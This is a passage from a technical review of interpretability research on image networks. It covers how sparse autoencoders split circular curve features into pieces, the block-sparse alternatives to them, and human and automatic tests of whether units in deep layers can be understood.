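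Gorton trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the part of mixed3b that has 5 x 5 filters, where the curve neurons are concentrated. The autoencoder had eight times as many directions as this part has channels. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, favouring those with strong activations, and trained on five billion activations, counting repeats.

Some of the learned features closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to drawn curves at orientations where no neuron did. One double-curve neuron split mainly into three features, one for each of its two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. The double feature's strongest activation fell and those of the other two rose, which supports this suspicion.

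Gorton describes the work as a very early report that relies on examples. A later experiment showed that many features are spread over several parts of the layer. Curve features were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 x 5 part. An autoencoder trained on that part alone can therefore miss features or capture only a portion of them.

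### Why a circle comes out in pieces

New detectors in the gaps could be previously unnoticed features, or they could be artifacts of the method, because a sparse autoencoder lowers its training loss by splitting a circle into pieces.

Suppose the activations for curves form a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder places n directions evenly around it. Four directions, 90 degrees apart, are enough to rebuild every point exactly, using the two nearest directions each time. Adding directions cannot improve on this, but it reduces the L1 penalty. If the autoencoder can use only one direction at a time, adding directions reduces the error instead:

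| Directions | Range over which each is active, two at a time | Average sum of coefficients | Average squared error, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 72° | 1.034 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 36° | 1.008 | 0.008 |
| 40 | 18° | 1.002 | 0.002 |

The coefficients must sum to at least 1, because they combine directions of length 1 to reach a point at distance 1. Each added direction brings the sum closer to 1 and makes each detector narrower, so an autoencoder with spare directions will put some of them in any gap. Gorton's features show that the layer represents curves at the missing orientations, but the number and width of those features depend heavily on the autoencoder's size and settings.

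Two autoencoders can also divide the same circle in different places, which makes their features hard to compare. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason why learned features often differ between runs.

They distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of directions rebuilds the whole shape. In *shattering*, different directions are active in different regions of the shape. In *dilution*, many overlapping directions are active together, and no small group is enough to rebuild it. With synthetic data, they came closest to capture with a limit of about four active directions at once. They then tested five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the language model Llama 3.1-8B and found mostly dilution.

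A researcher can try to regroup the features that belong to one shape afterwards. Comparing their directions is unreliable, because directions that belong to the same shape can be almost perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with activity patterns. Their model estimates which features tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. They consider this a workaround, because features with several roles make the groups less distinct.

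### Directions that go to waste

Splitting one shape into many pieces also leaves fewer directions for other features. Suppose the circle in the table is present in 10% of inputs and the autoencoder can use one direction for it at a time. Going from 20 directions to 40 reduces the average squared error by about 0.006 when the circle is present, or 0.0006 over all inputs, which is 0.00003 for each added direction. Using a direction for a simple on-off feature of the same strength removes an error of 1 whenever that feature occurs. The autoencoder therefore reduces its error more by splitting the circle further than by learning an on-off feature that occurs in fewer than about one input in 33,000.

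Shapes with more dimensions use up even more directions. For a shape of intrinsic dimension d, the error falls roughly as n^(−2/d), where n is the number of directions. Doubling n cuts the error to a quarter for a circle, but only to about 63% for a three-dimensional shape, which leaves much more error for further splitting to remove.

In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds* (2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath modelled this competition for directions. Under some conditions in their model, common manifolds use up so many directions that the autoencoder learns far fewer features than it has directions. They left open whether those conditions hold for real autoencoders.

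*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements from language models rather than convolutional networks, using 844 published autoencoders that cover all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Measures of shape, such as intrinsic dimension and curvature, predicted how quickly the error fell as directions were added, including variation that a layer's depth did not reliably explain. In a separate test with 150 synthetic shapes, intrinsic dimension governed how quickly the error fell, and curvature governed the error left at the largest size.

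If the same holds for image networks, sparse autoencoders should perform worst in the layers where intrinsic dimension peaks, such as those at the end of the first group of blocks in the ResNet discussed earlier. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Blocks of directions

Fel and colleagues change the unit that the penalty counts. They divide the learned directions into blocks of b directions each, and the penalty depends on how many blocks are active:

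$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\lVert x-zD\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_{2,0}.$$

D contains all the directions, and ‖z‖₂,₀ is the number of blocks with at least one non-zero coefficient. A block of two directions can reconstruct the whole circle exactly and counts as only one active unit at every angle, so splitting the circle into pieces no longer has any benefit.

They derive this objective from a statistical model in which each block is active with probability π. An active block's coefficients are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V, and the activation includes random noise of variance σ². The most probable coefficients then minimise the objective above, with

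$$\lambda=\sigma^2\log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\right).$$

A block is worth activating only if it reduces the first term by more than λ, and this threshold is higher when features are rarer or the data is noisier.

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues offer three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). In this table, "length" means the length of a block's list of coefficients.

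| Variant | How it computes the coefficients | How it selects blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | with a learned linear map, separate from the directions | keeps a fixed number of the longest blocks |
| Grassmannian | by projecting x onto the block's directions, which stay perpendicular, and applying one learned scale | keeps a fixed number of the longest blocks |
| Group Lasso | with a learned linear map, separate from the directions | shortens every block by a threshold and removes those that are shorter than it |

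For example, with a threshold of 2, the Group Lasso variant shrinks a block with coefficients 3 and 4 (length 5) to 1.8 and 2.4 (length 3). Its training loss also penalises the total length of the blocks instead of their number. None of the variants uses ReLU, which would make the coefficients non-negative and limit a block of two perpendicular directions to a quarter of the circle.

Fel and colleagues created a test with known answers by building artificial 128-dimensional activations from 128 factors. Half the factors were line segments, and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of four randomly chosen factors, without noise. The factors need about 237 dimensions in total, so they have to overlap. For each factor, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence, then measured R², the share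 of the factor's variance that this block alone could reconstruct.

The three variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible when the true subspaces are known. A standard sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53, and MFA scored 0.38. MFA also uses regions with several dimensions, but it assigns each activation to one region, and no single region can represent a sum of four factors. When Fel and colleagues let MFA sum contributions from several regions, its score rose to 0.88.

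These scores show that BSFs work when the data fit their assumptions. The artificial activations were sums of a few low-dimensional shapes, and the best vanilla model used blocks of four directions, enough for any of the factors. The score also favours compact descriptions. For each factor, it counted only as many of the standard autoencoder's directions as the factor has dimensions, so a circle cut into 20 pieces would score poorly even if the pieces together rebuilt it perfectly.

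### One loop in a 16-dimensional block

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with blocks of 16 directions on InceptionV1's activations, then gave the network drawings of curves at every orientation. One block was active at all orientations, while single neurons and ordinary autoencoder features each responded to a narrow range.

Let m(θ) be the block's contribution to the activation when the curve has orientation θ. It returns to its starting point after 360 degrees, so it can be written, apart from a constant, as a sum of Fourier modes:

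$$m(\theta)=\sum_{\omega=1,2,\dots}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big),$$

where a and b are fixed vectors in the block. Each mode traces a loop in its own plane. In the second mode, the angle within the plane is 2θ, so by the time the curve has turned once, the point has gone round twice. Orientations of 30 and 210 degrees both land at 60 degrees. The second mode therefore cannot tell a curve from the same curve after half a turn, and the third cannot distinguish orientations 120 degrees apart.

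| Mode | Times the loop winds round | Share of variance in the block | Share in the raw response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58.9% | 43.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 12.0% | 16.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 7.2% | 7.4% |

The complete path still goes round only once, because the first mode distinguishes any orientations that the others do not. Its intrinsic dimension is one, but its first three modes span six dimensions. Fel and colleagues emphasise those three, which carry 89% of the variance. But the variance in each mode declines gradually, and the fourth carries more than half as much as the third, so there is no obvious cutoff.

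This is the evidence for their claim that the curve neurons all read from one manifold. They also suggest that families that repeat every 180 degrees read from the second mode, but report no measurement connecting those neurons to the block.

### Ten bumps give nearly the same modes

This conclusion calls for some caution, partly because the people reporting it also propose the method. Fel et al. and Bhalla et al. are largely the same group, at the interpretability company Goodfire.

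Any response that depends continuously on the drawing returns to its starting point when the drawing does, so the closed loop is not evidence in itself. A Fourier series with enough modes can also fit any closed curve. Fel and colleagues recognise this second problem and compare their result with noise. They kept the first mode of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of equal strength, and passed this through the same block. Modes 2 and 3 then each carried about 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real response.

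This rules out random jitter, but it is an easy test to pass. The noise was independent at each of 1,800 orientations, so its variance was spread over about 900 modes. Real neurons respond similarly to nearly identical curves, and any response that changes smoothly with orientation will have most of its variance in the first few modes. Noise that is smooth over 20 or 30 degrees would be a harder test.

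Ordinary tuning curves can also produce these modes. Suppose each curve neuron's response is a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of s radians, centred on its preferred orientation. The variance in mode ω is then proportional to

$$e^{-\omega^2s^2}.$$

Shifting a bump around the circle doesn't change the strength of its modes, so this holds for any number of such neurons at any spacing. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, s is 0.349, and the first four modes carry about 43%, 30%, 16% and 7%, close to the 44%, 26%, 17% and 7% for the raw response in the table. So the higher modes are real, but they may just be another description of rotated neurons with bump-shaped tuning curves, which *curve detectors* had already reported.

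Block size also matters, because the ten curve neurons are ten coordinates of the layer and a block of 16 directions has room for all of them. The fact that training put them in one block is still informative, since training rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few blocks. A block of four directions would be a stricter test, because it could hold the first two modes but not ten separate neurons. For InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues report only blocks of 16.

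The idea that the neurons "read from" the loop is an even stronger claim. The loop consists of the layer's activations, which are the neurons' own outputs. One could test whether the network uses the loop as a unit by moving an activation along it and checking whether later layers respond as if the curve in the image had turned. Fel and colleagues carried out interventions of this kind only in SDXL, an image generator. They also don't report a barcode of the block's contributions from ordinary photographs, which would help because nothing guarantees a closed loop there.

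### Supplying the symmetry in advance

In 2024, Gorton proposed group crosscoders, another way to find rotated families. The researcher chooses a set of transformations, such as rotations and reflections. The crosscoder then learns shared features from the layer's activations on transformed versions of the same images, so each feature has a separate direction for every transformation. Comparing these directions shows the feature's symmetry. For example, a line detector's direction after a half turn should match its original direction, but a curve detector's should not.

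On mixed3b, the method grouped features into families that researchers had previously identified by hand, and separated them more clearly than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. A BSF does not require rotation to be specified beforehand, so it is better suited to finding unexpected families. A group crosscoder can reveal only symmetries among the transformations it is given, but it tests for rotation directly and does not require a family to fit into a subspace of a chosen size.

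### Later layers

Mixed3b is still an early layer. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* ends there, and the most complex features it describes include eye detectors and crude detectors for very small heads. The best evidence for blocks in a late layer comes from DINOv3, a transformer rather than a convolutional network. In its final layer, blocks used two to four dimensions on average, even when Fel and colleagues allowed them 16. One block's activity followed the amount of sunlight on 12 computer-generated objects as the sun moved around them. Continuous features can therefore exist in a network's final layer, but this example does not show whether a convolutional network's orientation loops persist to that depth.

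There is some reason to expect otherwise. In the middle layers of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that rotated copies become less prominent and horizontally flipped pairs become common, such as detectors for dog snouts that face left and right. This makes sense because dogs in photographs often face either way but are rarely upside down. A flipped pair is only two points, so it cannot form a loop.

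Fel and colleagues predict that deeper layers should instead contain a richer code for outlines, like one in area V4 of the visual cortex that represents both a boundary's curvature and its position around the object. They have not tested this, but a test could again use drawn outlines, varying both properties. Position around an object is an angle and curvature is not, so ideal responses would fill a band. A band has one loop and therefore the same Betti numbers as the circle of orientations, so the test would also have to measure intrinsic dimension.

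## Why features in deeper layers are hard to interpret

The test with drawn outlines requires a guess about which properties to vary, and nobody has a good guess for most deep layers. A layer's weights, neurons and activations could each suggest one, but each is hard to interpret for a different reason. Whether people find deep units harder to understand than shallow ones is a separate question, and the measurements are less discouraging than we might expect from the weights.

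### The same edge slice on two channels

Let the edge slice K, with columns −1, 0 and 1, read a brightness channel and then a channel that responds to curves shaped like ")". These are two possible patches:

$$\text{brightness}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&8\\2&2&8\\2&2&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{curve}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&6\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

K gives 24 − 6 = 18 on the brightness channel, so the right side is lighter than the left. It gives 9 − 0 = 9 on the curve channel, so there is a ")" on the right and none on the left. Halving the brightness of the photograph would halve the first output but hardly change the second, because a curve detector's output depends little on brightness.

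A filter has one slice per input channel and sums their outputs, so what it detects depends on which slice goes with which channel. Suppose a filter applies −K to a channel for "(" and K to a channel for ")". Its output is largest with "(" on the left and ")" on the right, as in the outline of a circle. If we swap the two slices, the filter responds to ")(" instead, as in the outline of an hourglass. Both filters contribute the same two points, K and −K, to a cloud of slices, so the cloud doesn't distinguish them. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* shows a real unit of the first kind, a circle detector in mixed3a that combines earlier curves with a more primitive circle detector.

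One remedy is to work out what a slice measures one or more layers further back. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, do this by multiplying the weights of adjacent layers, and they call the results expanded weights. For a slice w₂ that reads a channel produced by a single slice w₁, the expanded weight at position c is

$$W(c)=\sum_{a+b=c}w_1(a)\,w_2(b).$$

With several channels, one adds the results. If K is applied to a channel that averages brightness over a 3 x 3 patch, the expanded weights have columns proportional to −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, which describe a broad edge. If K is applied to a channel that K produced, the columns are proportional to 1, 0, −2, 0, 1, which describe a dark line. So the same nine weights can describe an edge or a line in the image, depending on the channel they are applied to.

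Expanding weights can also reveal a simpler structure in real networks. Neuron 208 in mixed3b gets its strongest inputs from several neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. When Voss and colleagues expanded the weights one layer further back, they found that these inputs together respond to the absence of colour in the centre. They also use expanded weights to skip "bottleneck" layers, which are often hard to interpret because they squeeze many channels into a few.

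The formula ignores ReLU, however, or replaces it with a linear step. The next table shows the effect when K reads the ReLU output of another K:

| Columns of the image | Pattern | Prediction from expanded weights | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | dark line | 18 | 9 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | edge to the right of centre | 9 | 9 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | light line | −18 | −9 |

The expanded weights suggest a line detector, but the actual unit responds equally to the dark line and the edge.

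They can also cancel out entirely. Boundary detectors such as mixed3b 345 respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. Let h be the amount of fine texture on the left minus the amount on the right. A unit that adds up a detector for each direction computes

$$\max(h,0)+\max(-h,0)=|h|,$$

but without ReLU the sum is h − h = 0. Voss and colleagues give this as a case where expanded weights wrongly suggest that a neuron two layers back has no influence. They suggest calculating the influence for particular images instead, which keeps track of the ReLU units that are active. In layer 9 of VGG16, a signal from the pixels has already passed through eight ReLU steps, so expanding all the way back to pixels is much riskier than expanding by one layer.

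Features in deeper layers are also hard to interpret because each filter has so many slices. A filter in layer 9 has 512, and researchers usually look at those with the largest weights. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the many slices with small weights matter.

### Neurons with several meanings

Knowing which channels a filter reads is useful only if we know what those channels represent, and some have no single meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) describes a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. It is in mixed4e, five blocks above mixed3b, and responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. An edge slice that reads this channel could be comparing cats on the left with cars on the right.

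The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each feature's reading is the projection of the activation onto its direction, with negative values set to zero. When one feature is active at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two projections are −0.5, which become 0. The two neurons therefore represent any one of the three features without error, although neither neuron has a meaning of its own. When two features are active together at strength 1, each reads only 0.5, so the arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

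Larger layers have much more room for distinct feature directions, but the features still interfere with each other. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have a typical correlation of 1/√512, or about 0.04, so 20 other active features would typically shift the measurement of one feature by about 0.2. That may be tolerable when a network only has to detect whether a feature is present. It is a bigger problem for someone trying to find a small circle in the activations, because the shift varies from image to image.

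Sparse autoencoders are the main remedy. Gorton found that a mixed3b neuron for boundaries with fur on one side splits into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. A neuron that researchers had been unable to categorise, in an earlier layer, splits into detectors for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and more complex striped patterns. These examples come from early layers. In a preliminary experiment on mixed5b, near the end of the network, most features were spread over several of the layer's parallel branches, and only a small fraction were concentrated in the 5 x 5 branch. An autoencoder for a deep layer therefore probably has to cover the whole layer, and even then it may split a curved feature into pieces.

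Single neurons can be meaningful despite superposition. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested this on conv5, the last convolutional layer of the image classifier AlexNet, by replacing the layer's 256 channels with random rotations of them. These rotations preserve all the information and all the distances between activations, but the rotated channels were significantly less interpretable than the originals. They should have been equally interpretable if meaning were spread evenly over all directions. The neurons are therefore special directions even in a late layer, although they don't always represent a single concept. A barcode could not detect this difference in interpretability because it would be identical before and after the rotation.

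### Ten dimensions and a million photographs

Edge filters in the first layer may differ in little more than their angle, but images that activate a dog-head detector can differ in the head's pose and size, how much of it is visible, the length and colour of the fur, and the lighting. If a layer represents each of these properties continuously, its activations for these images form a shape with as many dimensions as there are independent properties.

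The number of points needed grows very quickly with dimension. If each of d properties runs round a circle and we want m positions on each circle, a regular grid has

$$N=m^d$$

points. Eight positions were enough for a clear loop in the earlier example. Five circles at that spacing need 32,768 points, and ten need about 1.07 billion. We can also ask how many positions per dimension a sample of fixed size allows:

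| Sample | Points | 1 dimension | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered slices from the digit networks | 1,920 | 1,920 | 44 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Filtered slices from layer 9 of VGG16 | 78,643 | 78,643 | 280 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet training images | 1.28 million | 1.28 million | 1,131 | 17 | 4.1 |

Even if all of ImageNet's images were spread over a regular grid in ten dimensions, there would be only about four positions along each dimension, and four points on a circle barely form a loop. Real photographs don't fall on a regular grid, so their coverage is worse. The estimated dimension of the ResNet activations discussed earlier peaked at 93.5, and in a shape of that dimension, 10,000 images allow only 1.1 positions per dimension.

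Selecting similar photographs leaves too few images to study one property alone. Suppose we want to study pose and require four other properties each to fall within a chosen twenty-fourth of its range. If the properties are independent, this leaves 1.28 million / 24⁴, or about four images.

Synthetic images are a better remedy. Ten properties at 24 settings each have 63 trillion combinations, but varying them one at a time takes only 240 images. This can miss interactions, such as a unit that responds to fur only when the head faces left. Varying every pair of properties would catch interactions like this and take 45 × 576 = 25,920 images, which is still practical with computer graphics. The drawings of curves for InceptionV1 worked because they varied orientation and radius systematically, but someone had to know that those properties were worth varying.

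### No expected shape

Researchers could predict a circle in first-layer weights from photograph patches, without using a trained network. A slice in layer 9 is applied to patches of layer 8's channels instead of pixels. One could study those patches in the same way, with a separate point cloud for each of the 512 channels, and this would be worth doing because training builds slices out of such patches. But the same network produced both the patches and the slices, so agreement between them would mainly show that neighbouring layers are consistent with each other.

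When we don't know what shape to expect, it is hard to tell whether a regular pattern comes from the images or from the network's design. Voss and colleagues describe one such pattern, weight banding, in networks that average each channel over all positions after the last convolution. The weights in the last few layers of these networks all form horizontal bands, as in InceptionV1's mixed5b. The link to averaging suggests that the bands come largely from the network's design. A topological analysis of such a layer might find a dense cluster of horizontal lines, which would be easy to misattribute to horizons and tabletops in the images.

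The most practical substitute for an independent model is a second network. A researcher can describe the shape found in one training run, including the patterns along it, the filter settings and the expected length of its bar, and then test this description as a prediction on another run. The prediction could easily fail, since VGG16 and VGG19 have different circles in layer 5. Symmetry can sometimes provide a prediction too, as it does for families of rotated features, but no obvious rotation relates features such as a dog's ear and its tail.

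### A loop without a label

If the activations form a clear loop, the pictures could show a toy car rotating on a turntable, a disc whose hue runs through the colour wheel, or a statue lit by a circling lamp. As with weights, the barcode could look much the same in each case.

To find out what changes along the loop, we can give each point an angle for its position, then check which measured property of the images predicts that angle. We should test the prediction on images that weren't used to find the loop, because with enough candidate properties, one will fit by chance. Even a good fit on new images may be misleading, because several properties can change together. As the lamp circles the statue, both the shadows and the average brightness of the left side change, so either could explain the loop. We could tell them apart by moving the shadows while keeping that brightness fixed.

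A barcode can indicate that activations form a loop, but not whether the network uses it. Bhalla and colleagues tested this in the language model Llama 3.1-8B, where activations for the days of the week form a cycle. They gradually moved the activations from the average position for one day, such as Wednesday, to the average position for another, such as Thursday, and the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly. The equivalent for image classifiers is the test suggested earlier for the curve loop in InceptionV1.

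### Do people find deep units harder?

Researchers can measure whether people understand a unit after seeing images that activate it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for 767 units in nine networks, with over 130,000 responses. Each participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

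The average score was about 80% in all nine networks when the examples were photographs. No network did better than GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, although some were much larger or trained on far more data. Depth made little difference except in two networks trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. In those two, later layers were clearly *easier* to interpret than early ones. These results give little support to the simple claim that units become harder for people to understand with depth. However, Zimmermann and colleagues left out the very first convolutional layers, because people can interpret those directly from the weights.

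An 80% score can overstate how well people understand a unit. The two new images were normally the most and least activating ones available. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, scores dropped sharply. People apparently recognised what the unit responds to most but had a poor idea of the rest of its behaviour. For a feature that varies along a curve, the rest of the behaviour would contain most of the curve's shape.

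People can also succeed at the test without understanding the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which should have reduced accuracy to 50%. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, because they could rule out the wrong answer by its resemblance to the weakly activating examples. When scores are measured from these baselines instead of 50%, the transformer ranks above ResNet-50, reversing the order in the 2023 study. Nobody appears to have measured such a baseline for each layer, so the flat relationship with depth could also partly reflect how easy it is to eliminate an answer.

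### Automatic scores and newer tests

Human tests are too expensive for whole networks, so researchers have tried to predict the results by computer. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used a measure of how similar two images look. Its scores matched human results reasonably well in the first two groups of layers in ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well in later layers. This would be expected if the images that activate a deep unit are similar in meaning but not in appearance. The study then limited its other analyses to the earliest group of layers.

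*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), extended the idea to over 70 million units in 835 networks. Its score correlates well with existing human measurements, and more accurate networks tend to have less interpretable units. According to the project's page, a layer's location and width also influence its interpretability. This may not contradict the human study, since some effects can be detected in a sample of 70 million units but not in one of 767. But any score based on visual similarity needs separate checks in deep layers, where the earlier measure agreed least with human judgments.

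Colin and colleagues studied sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons and used a different task, in which people clicked where a feature would be active in a new image. On this task, a score of 50 corresponds to chance. They also asked people to describe features in words and measured how closely independent descriptions agreed.

| Network | Training | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
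|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All these features come from a network's last internal representation, so people can locate many very deep features in new images. DINOv2 had the highest confidence but the lowest clicking score and the lowest agreement, so high confidence can be misleading. The sample is only six models, all of them transformers, so the results may not apply to VGG16 or InceptionV1.

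Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions had higher clicking scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual neurons. Both results could be right, because a pattern across six network averages doesn't have to hold among the neurons within one network. The older test also didn't involve locating a unit's activity, so features with a clear location had no direct advantage.

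### Pictures made by optimisation

Many explanations of deep neurons also use feature visualisation, which starts with an image of noise and repeatedly adjusts it to increase a neuron's output. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends this method because it can separate what causes a neuron's response from what accompanies the cause in photographs. For example, a neuron that responds to photographs of dogs on grass might need only the dog.

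Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes feature visualisations the way it processes photographs. They made a visualisation for each output class of InceptionV1 and compared the activations it caused with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, so the activations from a visualisation of a cat were about as similar to those from a photograph of a cat as the activations from a photograph of a pizza were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

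The low scores in middle layers are a serious problem because researchers describe those layers as responding to parts of objects. Low scores in the earliest layers are a minor problem, since a synthetic image can reasonably differ from a photograph in its colours and fine textures. However, the test covers only output-layer units, whose correct meanings are known, so it does not show that visualisations of middle-layer units are wrong.

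Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the inputs that activate a unit most and least generally do not determine how it responds to inputs in between. For example, for x between 0 and 1, the functions x and x⁵⁰ are both smallest at 0 and largest at 1, so a visualisation would be the same for both. But at x = 0.8, the first gives 0.8 and the second about 0.00001. Someone with access to a network can also change its visualisations almost arbitrarily without noticeably affecting its outputs on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisation to explore, not to confirm, and always combining it with real images.

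Gorton followed similar advice for sparse autoencoder features, sampling photographs from ten intervals between zero and each feature's maximum activation. This is particularly important for a continuous family of features, where a moderate activation may mean either a weak example of the curve that activates the feature most or a strong example of a neighbouring curve.

### What counts as understanding a feature

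Researchers who traced the circuits of InceptionV1 are more optimistic than these results might suggest. *Zoom In* argues that tracing how neurons connect can reveal meaningful algorithms inside a network. One of its best-known examples is a car neuron. Voss and colleagues visualised the input that the neuron's weights favour at each position and found windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. This explains the neuron's response in terms of a car's parts and their arrangement, which a list of car photographs cannot do. The explanation also depends less on any one method, because the images and the weights both support it.

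A weakness of this approach is that it covers only some neurons, since a convincing explanation of one takes a lot of work and researchers naturally choose neurons that seem promising. The polysemantic neurons in the same network show that explanations in terms of single neurons are not always possible. Still, the argument for circuits does not require every neuron to represent a single feature, and the rotation experiment on AlexNet supports treating neurons as a sensible place to start.

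Carlsson sees a different gap, the lack of a geometry on the set of features. With one, we could see which features are close to each other and study groups instead of thousands of separate entries. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a related criticism, that sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, leaves the geometry of features unexplained. A dictionary lists directions but allows any arrangement of them, so it doesn't explain why neighbouring curve orientations should have related directions, or why the whole family should form a ring.

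Carlsson proposes building a graph of the features with methods like Mapper, which would address part of this criticism. A graph could show that the curve features form a ring, and its nodes could be easier to label than single features. But the ring would only describe the features, and we would still need to know why training produced it and whether later layers depend on it. The graph would also depend on how the researcher measures distance between features, and similar directions are not a reliable sign that two features belong to the same shape.

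Bhalla and colleagues go further and argue that geometric objects should replace single directions as the basic units of interpretation. If a feature covers only one patch of a curved shape, someone who labels it in isolation may miss its meaning or invent a false one. Pushing an activation along the feature's direction can also move it off the shape, which would explain why changing single features often has weak or erratic effects. Their evidence comes from language models, and the evidence for image classifiers is less complete.

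The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should let us do. Circuit researchers want to know how a unit computes its output, while the human studies measure whether people can predict it. If a geometric account is right, it should also improve prediction. To test this, researchers could give one group labels for single curve features and another group the whole ring of features with their angles, then ask both to predict a layer's response to new photographs. Asking them only to click on the right part of the image would not be enough, because both groups could find the curve without knowing which way it faces.

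## Building the known shapes into networks

Besides testing whether a shape helps predict a network's behaviour, researchers can build the shape into a network and see whether the network learns better. Dayton, Bou Hamdan and colleagues (2026), in *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty*, describe this as a shift from using topology only for analysing results to making it part of the learning process. Experiments with the circle and the Klein bottle show fairly clearly that ready-made edge filters help small networks, but it is much harder to show that the shape formed by those filters makes a difference.

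### A first layer fixed to the circle

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained their digit network on MNIST in three ways, then tested it on 26,032 house-number photographs from SVHN, converted to grey and resized to MNIST's 28 x 28 pixels. All three versions reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST. The SVHN scores are averages of three runs:

| First layer | Accuracy on SVHN |
|---|---|
| fixed to the primary circle | 28% |
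| fixed to random weights | 12% |
| trained normally | 11% |

A score of 28% is poor for reading digits, but the other two scores are close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The control with random weights shows that freezing the first layer is not enough by itself.

Normally trained networks of this design learn a clear primary circle in their first layer, yet here they transferred no better than networks with random filters. So a circle among the densest slices does not guarantee good transfer. The 70% of slices that the density filter discarded may respond to peculiarities of MNIST, such as its black background.

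The weights of an edge filter also add up to zero, which is useful for reasons unrelated to circles. On a uniform background of brightness 0.5, every K(θ) therefore gives 0, whereas a filter with nine random weights of standard deviation 1 typically gives about 1.5 or −1.5. On MNIST's black background, both give 0. House numbers have backgrounds of many brightnesses, so the fixed edges may have transferred better simply because background brightness doesn't affect their output. Random filters whose weights add up to zero would be a fairer control, but Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson don't say whether theirs did.

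The paper does not report a test of whether the circle itself matters. Such a test would need a first layer with the same edge information but no loop, such as 16 copies each of K, K′, −K and −K′. If this layer transferred as well as the circle, the topology would not matter.

### Loop length and accuracy

Transfer from SVHN to MNIST worked better than the reverse. A network trained on SVHN to about 85% accuracy scored 54% on MNIST. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson had hypothesised that networks with simpler topology generalise better, so they expected a stronger circle after training on SVHN. The longest loop's bar was indeed longer after training on SVHN (1.27) than after training on MNIST (1.10).

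This prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence. But the test covers only two data sets, and SVHN is more varied, with many fonts and some digits that look handwritten. More varied training images would probably improve transfer whatever shape the first layer had.

They also tracked the bar's length and the test accuracy during training, and both rose. Two quantities that rise and then level off are almost always strongly correlated. For example, if accuracy follows 1 − e^(−t) and the bar's length follows 1 − e^(−t/2), their correlation at t = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 0.98, although neither affects the other.

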